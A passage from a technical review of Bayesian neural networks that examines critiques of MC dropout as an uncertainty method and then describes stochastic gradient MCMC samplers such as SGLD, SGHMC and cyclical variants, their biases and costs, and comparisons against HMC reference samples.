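This falls as p rises, so the minimum is at p = 1, where nothing is dropped. The entropy term that favours dropout has a fixed size, so its share per example approaches zero as the dataset grows. In Gal and colleagues' experiment on artificial data, the epistemic uncertainty and the learned dropout rates both shrank as the dataset grew, and the estimated noise approached its true value.

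Osband and colleagues accept that learning the dropout rate eventually improves the approximation, but they point out that nobody has shown how quickly, or how large the error is in the meantime. Gal's experiments gave mixed results on whether a better variational objective means better predictions. With the assumed noise precision τ at 50, the dropout rates that scored better on the objective also gave better predictions on test data. With τ at 10, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout but did worse on test data. When he increased the dataset to 50 million points, better objective scores again went with better test performance. One explanation he offered was that the prior outweighs the data when the model is large for its dataset, as is usual in deep learning.

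### Sensitivity to settings

The formula for the network without inputs also makes the standard deviation proportional to the predicted value. If such a network predicted a temperature, the standard deviation would be about eleven times as large for 300 kelvin as for 27 degrees Celsius, although these are the same temperature. It would also be close to zero for any prediction close to zero.

Verdoja and Kyrki looked for the same effects in nonlinear networks with one input and one output, trained on 32,000 examples. The uncertainty again rose with the size of the output and with the dropout rate. It also depended strongly on whether the last layer had a bias, a constant that the network adds to its output and that dropout does not affect. On noisy data with a constant mean of 0.5, a network with this bias set all its other weights to zero and output the bias alone. Every mask therefore gave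 the same output, and the variance, which is the estimated epistemic uncertainty, was zero. Without the bias, the same network had a constant positive variance.

The link between uncertainty and output size is strongest when dropout acts just before the last linear layer, because nonlinear layers after the dropout can weaken it. Verdoja and Kyrki, who had run into the problem in their work on robot navigation, therefore suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely. Their networks were small, and they present their results as design guidance rather than a reason to abandon the method. But following this guidance means tuning the uncertainty to the task, and a posterior would need no such tuning once the model and prior are fixed.

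### An infinite divergence

The second objection is that Gal and Ghahramani's derivation discards a term that grows without limit. A KL divergence is finite only if the approximate distribution gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under the other distribution. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to the isolated points that make up the dropout distribution, so the divergence between them is infinite. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, concluded that standard variational inference with dropout distributions is impossible because the quantity to be minimised does not exist.

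Their repair shows that one can subtract the infinite part cleanly. Take a single weight that equals m with probability p and 0 otherwise, and blur both points as Gal and Ghahramani did, with a standard deviation of σ. If π is the density of the prior, the divergence is approximately

p log(p/π(m)) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/π(0)) + log(1/σ) − 1.42

Only the third term depends on σ. It is about 76 when σ is 10⁻³³, but it is the same for every m. The first two terms, which contain the weight-decay penalty, stay finite.

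Hron and colleagues proved that this works in general. As the blur shrinks, the divergence minus a suitable constant approaches a finite limit, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. They showed that a second approach, from Gal's thesis, has the same limit. It leaves the points sharp and replaces the prior with one on a fine grid. Their proof also does not need the original derivation's assumptions that layers are very wide and that the trained weights look like draws from a Gaussian. Neither assumption is sure to hold after training.

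So dropout training does minimise a well-defined quantity, the one practitioners were already using. Hron and colleagues also gave an example in which this quantity behaves sensibly. When a Gaussian in many dimensions is approximated by one confined to fewer dimensions, minimising the quantity keeps the directions in which the original varies most, as principal component analysis does.

However, unlike the ordinary KL divergence, the quasi-KL divergence can have a nonzero minimum, and it doesn't give a lower bound on p(D), which Bayesians use to compare models and priors. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users of dropout have to find the prior length-scale by trial and error on validation data. Minimising the quasi-KL divergence also favours points where the posterior density is high, even if there is very little probability around them, as in a tall, extremely thin spike.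 Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising it gives a good approximation to the posterior.

### Has dropout changed the model?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout changes the model and that the dropout distribution is a poor fit to the original model's posterior. They tested it on a problem with a known solution. The true curve is a weighted sum of ten bumps at fixed positions, and the ten weights must be inferred from noisy observations. The exact posterior over the weights is a single ten-dimensional Gaussian. The dropout distribution instead consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate curves, each of which is the fitted curve with a different subset of its bumps removed. None of them is the true curve, so the dropout distribution gives the true curve zero probability. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared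 with 3.19 for a family of independent Gaussians and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian family they tried.

Any finite collection of networks would get the same infinite score, including a deep ensemble or even a stored set of perfect posterior samples, so the score is a weaker objection to dropout than it looks. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that every approximate method is "non-Bayesian" in some respect, and that methods should be compared by how closely their averaged predictions match the exact ones. A few well-chosen networks can do well on that test. They were defending deep ensembles, but their argument also answers the complaint about dropout's point masses.

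An MCMC method fills in the posterior as it collects more samples, but dropout keeps returning to a fixed set of points, each made by setting some of the same trained weights to zero. The dropout distribution therefore has many peaks even if the true posterior has only one. If the true posterior has two distant peaks, training can move the whole set of points but cannot place one part of it on each peak. Gal and Ghahramani expected the predictive distribution to have many peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that these peaks come from the design of the method and carry no information about the data.

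The claim that dropout changes the model rests on a different reading of the method, in which each weight has an on/off switch that is on with prior probability p. This creates a new model whose prior favours networks with many weights exactly zero. MC dropout then finds a single best estimate of the weights and draws the switches from their prior, whereas a proper Bayesian treatment would also update the switch probabilities on the data. On this reading, all the disagreement between passes comes from switches whose distribution is never updated on the data, which also explains why the spread need not shrink with more data.

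The best available reply is in Gal's thesis, which considers a "spike and slab" prior. This prior gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab). Gal used further approximations to derive the best approximate posterior for this prior, and found that its structure closely resembles the dropout distribution. Dropout would then approximate the posterior of a reasonable model, though not the one with a Gaussian prior. Much of the objection therefore still holds. Gal also raised the possibility that the dropout rate is a parameter of the model rather than of the approximation, in which case adjusting it changes the posterior being approximated.

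### Why the uncertainty cannot peak in a gap

The objections so far concern the distribution over weights, but users care about predictions, and a poor distribution over weights could still give good ones. Foong and colleagues therefore asked what the predictive uncertainty can look like. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout on those units and not on the inputs. Its output is Σ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) plus a constant, where each aᵢ is a fixed linear function of the input plus a constant. The masks are independent, so

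Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))²

Each squared term is zero up to some point and then rises like a parabola, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex.

Because the variance is convex, its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two groups of training data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them, however wide the gap. For example, two units that respond to x and to −x, each with a weight variance of 1, give a variance of x², which is lowest at x = 0. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every distribution in the family. Foong and colleagues also ignored the data and trained a 50-unit network directly to reproduce a variance with a peak in the middle, but the closest fit was an almost flat curve.

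A convex variance is not always a fault, since the exact posterior of Bayesian linear regression also has one. They therefore tested dropout on a problem with two groups of points in a plane, comparing it with HMC and with the Gaussian process that the network becomes as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed almost perfectly, and both were much less certain in the gap between the groups than near the data. MC dropout was as confident in the gap as at the data. The model therefore implies uncertainty in the gap that the dropout approximation fails to capture.

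The proof no longer applies to networks with a second hidden layer. Each unit feeding the last weights is now the output of a network itself, so it can be most active in the gap, which makes the variance peak there. Foong and colleagues proved that dropout networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance arbitrarily closely, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. This result fails if dropout is also applied to the inputs, because the variance then cannot be small at both of two points where the predictions differ greatly, however deep the network.

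Training may not find a good distribution even when one exists. On the same problem, Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviation of trained networks with that of the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line through both groups. MC dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the data, and extra layers did not help. When they started variational training from a solution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty. At least part of the fault must therefore lie in the objective, the same one that the mathematical repair had made sound.

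They also tested whether this matters in practice with active learning, in which a model selects the next example to be labelled. The data were measurements from a ship's propulsion system, with 14 input variables. Each model started with five random examples and added 50 more, each time selecting the one with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the error on test data. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

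| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen examples | Dropout, random examples | Gaussian process, chosen examples | Gaussian process, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing examples by their uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. It tripled the error of a dropout network with one hidden layer and made little difference in deeper ones. The dropout network missed whole clusters of data because its uncertainty stayed high at clusters already sampled heavily, which is the problem Osband raised, here observed in a real dataset.

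Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it. Most of its variation lies along one direction, so many points lie between others. They regard the problem as most relevant to inputs with few dimensions. Papers also disagree somewhat about depth. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed considerable uncertainty in a gap, though less than HMC did. But that network used independent Gaussians instead of dropout, and its author tuned the balance between prior and data, which Foong and colleagues had kept fixed.

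### A recent test with 15, 50 and 150 points

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated this kind of comparison with varying amounts of data. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from the sum of a sine wave and a random parabola, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. As references, they used a Gaussian process and a two-hidden-layer Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a self-tuning version of HMC.

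Both references gave narrow intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's spread was nearly constant across the whole range. Noisier data made it wider everywhere, but it still did not rise in the gap. The result was the same in two dimensions, where the test region was a hole in the middle of the data. A dropout network with two layers of 124 units, trained on 10,000 points, made large errors in the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere. No theorem rules out higher variance in such regions for these networks, since they had two hidden layers.

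Djupskås and colleagues then trained the dropout network from several random starts and pooled the predictions. The networks agreed near the data and diverged in the gap, so the pooled spread had roughly the same shape as the references. Training without dropout brought the shape even closer. The improvement therefore seems to come from the different starts, which deep ensembles also use, rather than the masks. MC dropout is attractive because it takes little computation, and training several networks gives up that advantage.

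These are small networks on artificial problems, and Djupskås and colleagues write that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. The references are also an imperfect match, since the sampled network used smooth tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU units. The dropout rate and weight decay stayed fixed as the data grew from 15 points to 150. This is common practice, but it leaves out the main reply to Osband, which is to learn the dropout rate. Learning the rate would more obviously help the spread shrink with more data than help it rise in a gap in the data.

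## How does stochastic gradient MCMC sample the posterior, and what does it cost?

Dropout can only produce copies of one trained network with some units removed, whereas stochastic gradient MCMC (SG-MCMC) can produce networks with different weights. It keeps adjusting the weights while adding noise, so that they move through regions of high posterior probability, and it saves a copy of them from time to time. With small enough steps and enough time, the saved copies are samples from the posterior. In practice, runs use larger steps and stop much earlier, so their samples are only approximate.

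### Langevin dynamics and the accept/reject test

SG-MCMC is based on Langevin dynamics, which in physics describes a particle that slides downhill while random collisions knock it about. If the height of the landscape is the negative logarithm of the posterior, the most probable networks lie in the valleys. Ordinary training aims for the bottom of a valley, where the particle would come to rest if there were no collisions. Collisions of the right strength keep it moving, and the share of its time that it spends in each region equals that region's posterior probability.

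A computer has to follow this motion in steps. With a step size of e, each step is

change in w = (e/2) × (gradient of the log posterior) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance e for each weight. The gradient part shrinks in proportion to e, but the typical size of the noise shrinks only in proportion to √e. If e becomes 100 times smaller, the gradient part also becomes 100 times smaller, and the noise only ten times.

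Finite steps introduce an error because the slope changes along the way. The classic correction is the Metropolis–Hastings test, which treats each step as a proposal. The test compares the posterior at the old and new weights, adjusts for how likely the step would be in each direction, and accepts the proposal with the resulting probability. Otherwise, the weights stay where they were. This makes the long-run distribution exactly the posterior at any step size, but both the test and the gradient require computation on every training example at every step.

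### The SGLD update

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, avoided both calculations. Their method, SGLD, changes the weights at each step by

Δw = (e/2) [ ∇ log p(w) + (N/n) Σ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ] + η

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards the prior, and with a Gaussian prior it is ordinary weight decay. The sum over a random batch of n examples out of N pulls them towards fitting the labels. Multiplying this sum by N/n makes it equal, on average, to the sum over the full dataset. The last term, η, is Gaussian noise with variance e, drawn anew at each step. Without η, the formula is plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of eN/2 on the average loss.

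Welling and Teh left out the accept/reject test because the probability of a rejection approaches zero as the steps shrink. They therefore made the step size fall over time, with a schedule such as

eₜ = a(b + t)^(−γ), with γ above 0.5 and at most 1

Under this schedule, the step sizes have an infinite sum, so the weights can reach the probable regions from any starting point. The sum of their squares is finite, which limits the accumulated error.

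The same schedule gradually moves SGLD from training to sampling. The random choice of batch also adds noise, with variance e²V/4, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate. Early in the run, batch noise is larger than the injected noise, and SGLD behaves like ordinary training. As e falls, the batch noise shrinks faster, and the injected noise eventually dominates.

Users discard the networks from the early phase, called the burn-in, because they still depend on the starting point. They also thin the rest by keeping networks only at intervals, because successive ones are almost identical. For example, in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) made 200 passes through the MNIST digits and saved the weights every 100 batches. This gave them 1,000 networks, from which they discarded those saved in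 the first 100 passes. When the step size falls during sampling, later samples are more alike than earlier ones, so Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size when they average.

Their first test had only two parameters and 100 data points, with a posterior that has two peaks. SGLD reproduced the posterior very accurately, but took a million steps (10,000 passes through the data, one point at a time). With falling step sizes, the error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of steps, according to *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018). Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many if the samples were independent. Because of this inefficiency, most applications keep the step size constant and accept some bias.

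### How large is the bias?

In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) attribute the bias of most SG-MCMC methods to their small batches and lack of an accept/reject test.

Suppose w is the unknown mean of N = 1,000 observations, each with a variance of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample average, with a variance of 1/N = 0.001. SGLD uses batches of n = 10, drawn with replacement. The gradient for one observation is xᵢ − w, so the update becomes

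new w = (1 − eN/2) × old w + (eN/2) × (batch average) + η

Each step shrinks the distance from the sample average by the factor 1 − eN/2 and then adds noise from the batch and from η. In the long run, the variance lost through shrinking equals the variance gained from noise, which gives

variance = (1 + eN²/4n) / (N(1 − eN/4))

The term eN/4 comes from taking finite steps without the test, and the term eN²/4n comes from the batches. If both were zero, the variance would be exactly 1/N. The table compares two step sizes and includes Langevin dynamics on the full dataset without the test. The last two columns show how long the initial error takes to shrink to a little over a third of its size.

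| Method | Step size e | Variance ÷ true variance | Steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, batches of 10 | 0.0001 | 3.59 | 20 | 0.2 |
| SGLD, batches of 10 | 0.000001 | 1.025 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Full dataset | 0.0001 | 1.026 | 20 | 20 |

At the larger step size, the missing test alone would inflate the variance by under 3% (see the full-data row), so almost all the bias comes from the batches. Plain stochastic gradient descent, with no injected noise, would already have 2.56 times the true variance at this step size, so most of SGLD's apparent uncertainty is a side effect of the batch size and the learning rate. Reducing the step size by a factor of 100 nearly removes the bias, but the chain then takes 100 times as many steps to lose its dependence on its starting point. Thinning the chain to reduce the correlation between saved values to 5% means keeping one value in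 about 60 at the larger step size and one in about 6,000 at the smaller.

The table also shows that small batches save no computation once the bias has to be small. SGLD with tiny steps and full-data Langevin dynamics with larger ones both need 20 passes through the data for a bias of about 2.5%. Brosse and colleagues cite general results showing that plain SGLD takes as much computation as the full-data method to reach a given accuracy. Welling and Teh had already estimated that crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, or one pass through the data, and wrote that their method is "not a silver bullet". SGLD's practical advantage is that it quickly gives a rough answer on a large dataset, which full-data sampling cannot do.

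More data can make the problem worse. Practitioners usually set the step size in proportion to 1/N, and Brosse and colleagues proved that the variance of SGLD then stops shrinking as N grows. In the example, raising N to a million and reducing e to 0.0000001 gives a variance of about 0.0026, while the true variance is 0.000001. Osband found the same fault in dropout, whose spread also need not shrink as data accumulate. The remedy is clearer for SGLD, because smaller steps or larger batches remove the bias with a known amount of extra computation.

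Brosse and colleagues also analysed a remedy that reduces the batch noise itself. It computes each example's gradient at a fixed reference point near the posterior's peak and subtracts it from that example's current gradient. In the example above, this cancels the batch noise completely. In their experiments with logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, the corrected method's mean approached the posterior's peak as N grew, while the means of SGLD and plain gradient descent stayed a fixed distance from it. But their proofs assume a posterior with a single peak. A neural network's posterior has many, so one reference point would not work for all of them.

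### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin dynamics moves in a random walk and often returns to places it has already visited. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) adds momentum, so it can travel far between samples. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, compare HMC to a hockey puck sliding on frictionless ice of varying height. The puck's position represents the weights w, and the height U(w) is again the negative log posterior. One round of HMC works as follows.

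1. Give the puck a random push by drawing a momentum r for each weight from a Gaussian.
2. Let it slide for a number of small steps. In each one, the slope changes the momentum and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Compute the total energy H = U(w) + ½‖r‖² at the start and the end, and accept the new weights with probability exp(H at start − H at end), or 1 if the energy fell.

If the sliding were simulated exactly, it would conserve energy, and HMC would accept every proposal, however distant. The finite steps introduce a small error, which the acceptance test corrects. If the energy rises by 0.1, HMC accepts the proposal with probability 0.90. Unlike SG-MCMC, HMC applies this test and uses the full dataset for every gradient, so in the long run its samples have the right distribution. A run of practical length may still miss some peaks of the posterior.

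Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, compared full-data and small-batch gradients in a related method, which repeatedly moves and reweights a population of networks. With HMC-style moves on MNIST, a network of about 62,000 weights took 10,659 seconds with the full dataset and reached 98.0% accuracy. With batches of 500, it took 453 seconds and reached 97.6%. The loss of accuracy was larger on a similar dataset of clothing images, from 89.6% to 88.1%. Using small batches for the first 90% of the run and all the data for the rest took about a seventh of the full-data time and lost almost no accuracy. These accuracy figures do not measure how well each method reproduces the posterior.

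### Momentum with small batches

Chen and colleagues first tried replacing HMC's gradient with one computed from a small batch. They compared the resulting noise to a random wind blowing on a puck, which drifts further and further away because there is no friction to dissipate the added energy. They proved that the distribution spreads out over time and tends towards a uniform one, which can be very far from the posterior. The accept/reject test could correct this, but it would need the full dataset again and would reject most proposals after a long simulated trajectory.

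Their solution, stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC), adds friction to remove the energy that the noise puts in. Let v be the velocity, G the batch estimate of the slope of U, s the learning rate and f the friction. Each step is

v ← (1 − f)v − sG + noise with variance 2(f − b)s

w ← w + v

The number b is an estimate of the batch noise. The formula subtracts it because the batch already supplies that much noise. Without the added noise, the method is gradient descent with momentum, and the common momentum setting of 0.9 corresponds to f = 0.1. With f = 1 and b = 0, the old velocity has no effect and the method reduces to SGLD.

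Friction restores the right distribution only if b matches the batch noise, which nobody knows exactly in a real network. The simplest choice is b = 0, but *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains that the friction then does not balance the combined noise, so the samples are biased. As with SGLD, the bias disappears only as the step size approaches zero.

Momentum helps most when the posterior is long and narrow. Chen and colleagues sampled from a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and SGHMC estimated its covariance more accurately than SGLD, with much less correlation between samples. On MNIST, a network with 100 hidden units also reached a low test error much sooner with SGHMC than with SGLD. In a model of movie ratings, however, SGHMC and SGLD had nearly the same error (0.8411 and 0.8412), and both did better than ordinary training (0.854). Updating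 the velocity adds negligible arithmetic, so a step of SGHMC takes about as long as a step of SGLD.

### Cyclical step sizes

Momentum helps the weights move within a valley, but they can still fail to leave it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argue that the small steps needed for accurate sampling trap the chain around one peak of the posterior. They divide a run into cycles. In each one, the step size starts large and falls to nearly zero along a cosine curve. If a cycle has L steps and the largest step size is e₀, the step size after j steps of the cycle is

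e = (e₀/2) [cos(πj/L) + 1]

The first part of the cycle injects no noise, so it works as ordinary training and moves the weights to a new region. The last part adds the noise and saves samples. The step size then jumps back to a large value, which pushes the weights out of that region.

In a test on a two-dimensional distribution with 25 peaks, four SGLD chains of 50,000 steps reached only four of the peaks, while four cyclical chains reached all 25. Zhang and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a common image network, for 200 passes through the data. They saved three networks in each of four cycles and averaged the predictions of all 12. "Snapshot" in the table is an existing method that uses the same cycles but adds no noise and saves one network per cycle. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

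| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with momentum | 5.17 | 22.98 |
| SGLD | 5.20 | 23.23 |
| SGHMC | 4.93 | 22.60 |
| Snapshot with momentum | 4.39 | 20.81 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.29 | 20.55 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 4.27 | 20.50 |

The cycles account for most of the improvement. Snapshot cut the error on CIFAR-10 by 0.78 points compared with ordinary training, and cyclical SGHMC cut it by only another 0.12. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, Snapshot was slightly more accurate than cyclical SGHMC (77.14% against 77.11%), though cyclical SGHMC had a better log-likelihood. As in the small regression problems of Djupskås and colleagues, visiting different solutions seems to matter more than the noise around each one.

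These runs also depart from the posterior in two ways. First, each 50-pass cycle sampled only during the last 10 passes on CIFAR-10 and the last three on CIFAR-100, whereas even the one-weight example took 20 passes to lose the influence of its starting point at a bias of 2.5%. Second, Zhang and colleagues used tempering, which changes the strength of the noise so that the chain targets a power of the posterior instead of the posterior. They found that tempering improved the results and suggested that it helps because neural networks have more parameters than necessary.

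### Adaptive step sizes

All these methods are sensitive to the step size. It has to be small enough for the steepest part of the posterior landscape, which makes sampling needlessly slow everywhere else. Earlier methods gave each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients, as popular training algorithms do. Rajpal and colleagues point out that this changes the sampled distribution unless a correction is added, and that the correction takes too much computation for large networks.

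Rajpal and colleagues' own method, SA-SGLD, uses one step size for all the network's weights and varies it over time. The method keeps a running average of the squared length of the gradient and shortens the step when this average is large, within fixed limits such as half and twice the normal step. Shorter steps produce more samples in steep regions, so each sample is weighted by its step size. This corrects for the changing step, but their theorem still includes a bias proportional to the base step size.

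They tested SA-SGLD on MNIST with a network of three fully connected layers. With a Gaussian prior, the two samplers had about the same accuracy, 95.2% for SGLD and 95.3% for SA-SGLD. They also tried a horseshoe prior, which favours weights very close to zero but allows a few large ones, making parts of the posterior very steep. Here SA-SGLD raised accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1% and lowered the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) from 0.086 to 0.080. Changing the prior had a much larger effect than changing the sampler, cutting plain SGLD's negative log-likelihood from 0.192 to 0.086. The clearer benefit of SA-SGLD was stability, as it kept working at step sizes that made plain SGLD diverge.

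### Microcanonical sampling

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted microcanonical Langevin dynamics, a newer full-data sampler, to small batches. In this sampler, the weights move at constant speed and the gradient changes only their direction. The total energy stays fixed, and random changes of direction keep the path from repeating itself. In continuous time, random changes of any strength leave the posterior undisturbed if they are equal in all directions. Noise in the mini-batch gradients already changes the direction randomly, so Sommer and colleagues hoped to add no further noise.

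A direct version failed because batch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others. On a stretched ten-dimensional Gaussian, a measure of squared bias was 0.003 with equal noise in all directions and 0.245 with unequal noise, which was worse than SGLD's 0.184. Sommer and colleagues therefore estimate each weight's gradient noise with a running average and rescale the weights to make the noise roughly equal. This reduced the squared-bias measure to 0.038. The rescaling is approximate because it treats each weight separately and ignores how the noise levels vary across weight space.

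On larger networks the method also became numerically unstable. The energy should stay constant, so any change in it measures the error of a step. Their algorithm lengthens or shortens the step by 2% based on recent energy errors, and undoes any step whose error is in roughly the top 2%. They describe this as a replacement for the Metropolis–Hastings test that needs little computation, but it uses a fixed cutoff instead of the test's acceptance probability, so it does not make the samples exact.

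Before the larger experiments, they tested the rescaled version without these safeguards on three small regression datasets. With the same number of passes through the data, it beat SGHMC on all three. They write that it closed the gap to the full-data sampler. The log-likelihoods support this on two of the datasets, but on the third, about the energy use of buildings, it scored 2.02 and the full-data sampler scored 2.20. The next table shows the full method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with a 22-million-weight vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The log-likelihood is for the averaged prediction, and higher is better.

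| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 log-lik. | Imagenette accuracy (%) | Imagenette log-lik. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95 | −0.303 | 76.88 | −0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.04 | −0.291 | 75.78 | −0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40 | −0.258 | 76.38 | −0.782 |
| Microcanonical | 91.35 | −0.260 | 77.32 | −0.771 |

The new sampler matched cyclical SGLD on CIFAR-10 and did somewhat better on Imagenette. It was also less sensitive to the initial step size than SGHMC, which matters because each failed setting wastes a run. All the samplers had a better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble, so sampling around each solution helped here. But the chains started from several separately trained networks, so the method still requires training an ensemble.

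### Costs compared with MC dropout

A step of SGLD or SGHMC takes about as long as a step of ordinary training because computing the gradient takes most of the time in both. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a cyclical run used the same 200 passes through the training data as ordinary training. The extra work is in choosing more settings, such as the step-size schedule, the burn-in and the temperature, and in running longer if the samples have to be faithful to the posterior. Running several chains multiplies the computation by the number of chains. Four cyclical SGHMC chains of 200 passes each reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 4.27% to 3.95%.

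A sampler can start from an existing network to shorten the burn-in. It still has to run to produce samples, whereas MC dropout can use a dropout-trained network as it is.

The methods differ more in storage. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, which take 45 megabytes at four bytes each. The table compares the methods' requirements for a network of this size, using the sample counts of Zhang and colleagues and the usual ensemble of five.

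| Method | Training runs | Networks stored | Storage (MB) | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 | 45 | often 10 to 100 |
| SGLD or SGHMC, one chain | 1 | 20 | 900 | 20 |
| Cyclical SG-MCMC | 1 | 12 | 540 | 12 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 225 | 5 |

At prediction time, SG-MCMC need not be slower than MC dropout, since averaging 20 networks takes 20 passes with either method. But if a network uses dropout only near the output, MC dropout can compute the earlier layers once and reuse the result in every pass. SG-MCMC usually can't do this because its samples differ in every weight. Storing 1,000 samples of ResNet-18 would take 45 gigabytes, and using them all would take 1,000 passes per prediction.

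### Compressing the samples

One way to avoid these costs is to train a single student network to reproduce the average prediction. Anoop Korattikara and colleagues introduced this method in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015). While SGLD runs, its current network acts as a teacher and gives class probabilities for a batch of inputs. The student then takes one training step towards those probabilities. The loss for an input x is

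−Σ p(y | x, w) log S(y | x)

where w is the teacher's current weights, S is the student's prediction, and the sum runs over the classes. The teacher keeps changing, so the best the student can do is to match the average over all the teachers. If half of them give a class probability 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student gives 0.5. There is no need to save the teachers, and each prediction takes one pass through one network.

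The student loses the information about disagreement, so its output gives the predictive entropy but not the mutual information. Training also makes the student match the average only on the kinds of input in the training data. Korattikara and colleagues therefore added noise to some training inputs, but this cannot cover every unfamiliar input.

*Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2018) instead compresses the distribution over weights. It runs SGLD to collect samples and trains a generator, a network that turns a random vector into a complete set of weights. A second network learns to distinguish generated weights from real SGLD samples, and training adjusts the generator to make this harder. One can then discard the samples and generate as many networks as needed, so it is still possible to measure how much the networks disagree. Prediction still requires a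 separate pass through each generated network, and any bias in the SGLD samples carries over to the generator.

The generator can also be large, because it has to output every weight of the original network. If its last layer is fully connected and receives 100 hidden units, that layer needs 100 numbers for each of those weights, so the generator saves space only if it replaces more than 100 saved samples. Generators trained in this way are known to miss some peaks of the distribution they imitate, which would remove some of the variety among the sampled networks.

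## Which method comes closest to the exact posterior?

Measuring how close a method comes to the exact posterior requires samples from that posterior. For image classifiers, researchers mostly use the samples that Izmailov and colleagues collected with full-data HMC. In their comparison, SG-MCMC with cyclical step sizes came closest among the methods that need less compute than HMC, but they did not test MC dropout. Later studies suggest that one dropout network is about as close as a small deep ensemble, and that an ensemble of dropout networks is closer still. All of these results depend on the HMC samples representing the posterior accurately, which some researchers doubt.

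### The reference run

Izmailov and colleagues used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation rescales each image's signals using the other images in the batch, so they replaced it with a version that treats each image separately, which made the posterior well defined. They also replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones, which made the posterior smooth and led HMC to accept more of its proposals. They did not use data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips the training images, because it makes the posterior density itself random.

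The researchers set the length of each HMC trajectory to πa/2, which would make each sample independent of the last if the posterior were a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation a. For a, they used the standard deviation of the prior, arguing that in large networks the prior largely determines the scale of the posterior. A prior variance of 1/5 gives a length of 0.702, so with steps of 0.00001 each sample takes 70,248 steps, each requiring a full pass through the data. Larger steps would have reduced computation, but in a test, making them five times as large lowered the average acceptance probability from 72% to 46%.

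They ran three chains from different random starts. Each produced 290 samples, of which they discarded the first 50, leaving 720 in all. In total, the chains made about 61 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred. They used 512 of Google's TPU processors and released the samples so that others could test their own methods against them.

### Agreement and total variation

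Two networks with quite different weights can make the same predictions, so Izmailov and colleagues compared predictions. Their first measure, agreement, is the share of test images for which the method and HMC rank the same class first. The second is total variation, which also takes the probabilities into account. For n test images, it is

total variation = (1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ | p_HMC(j | xᵢ) − p(j | xᵢ) |

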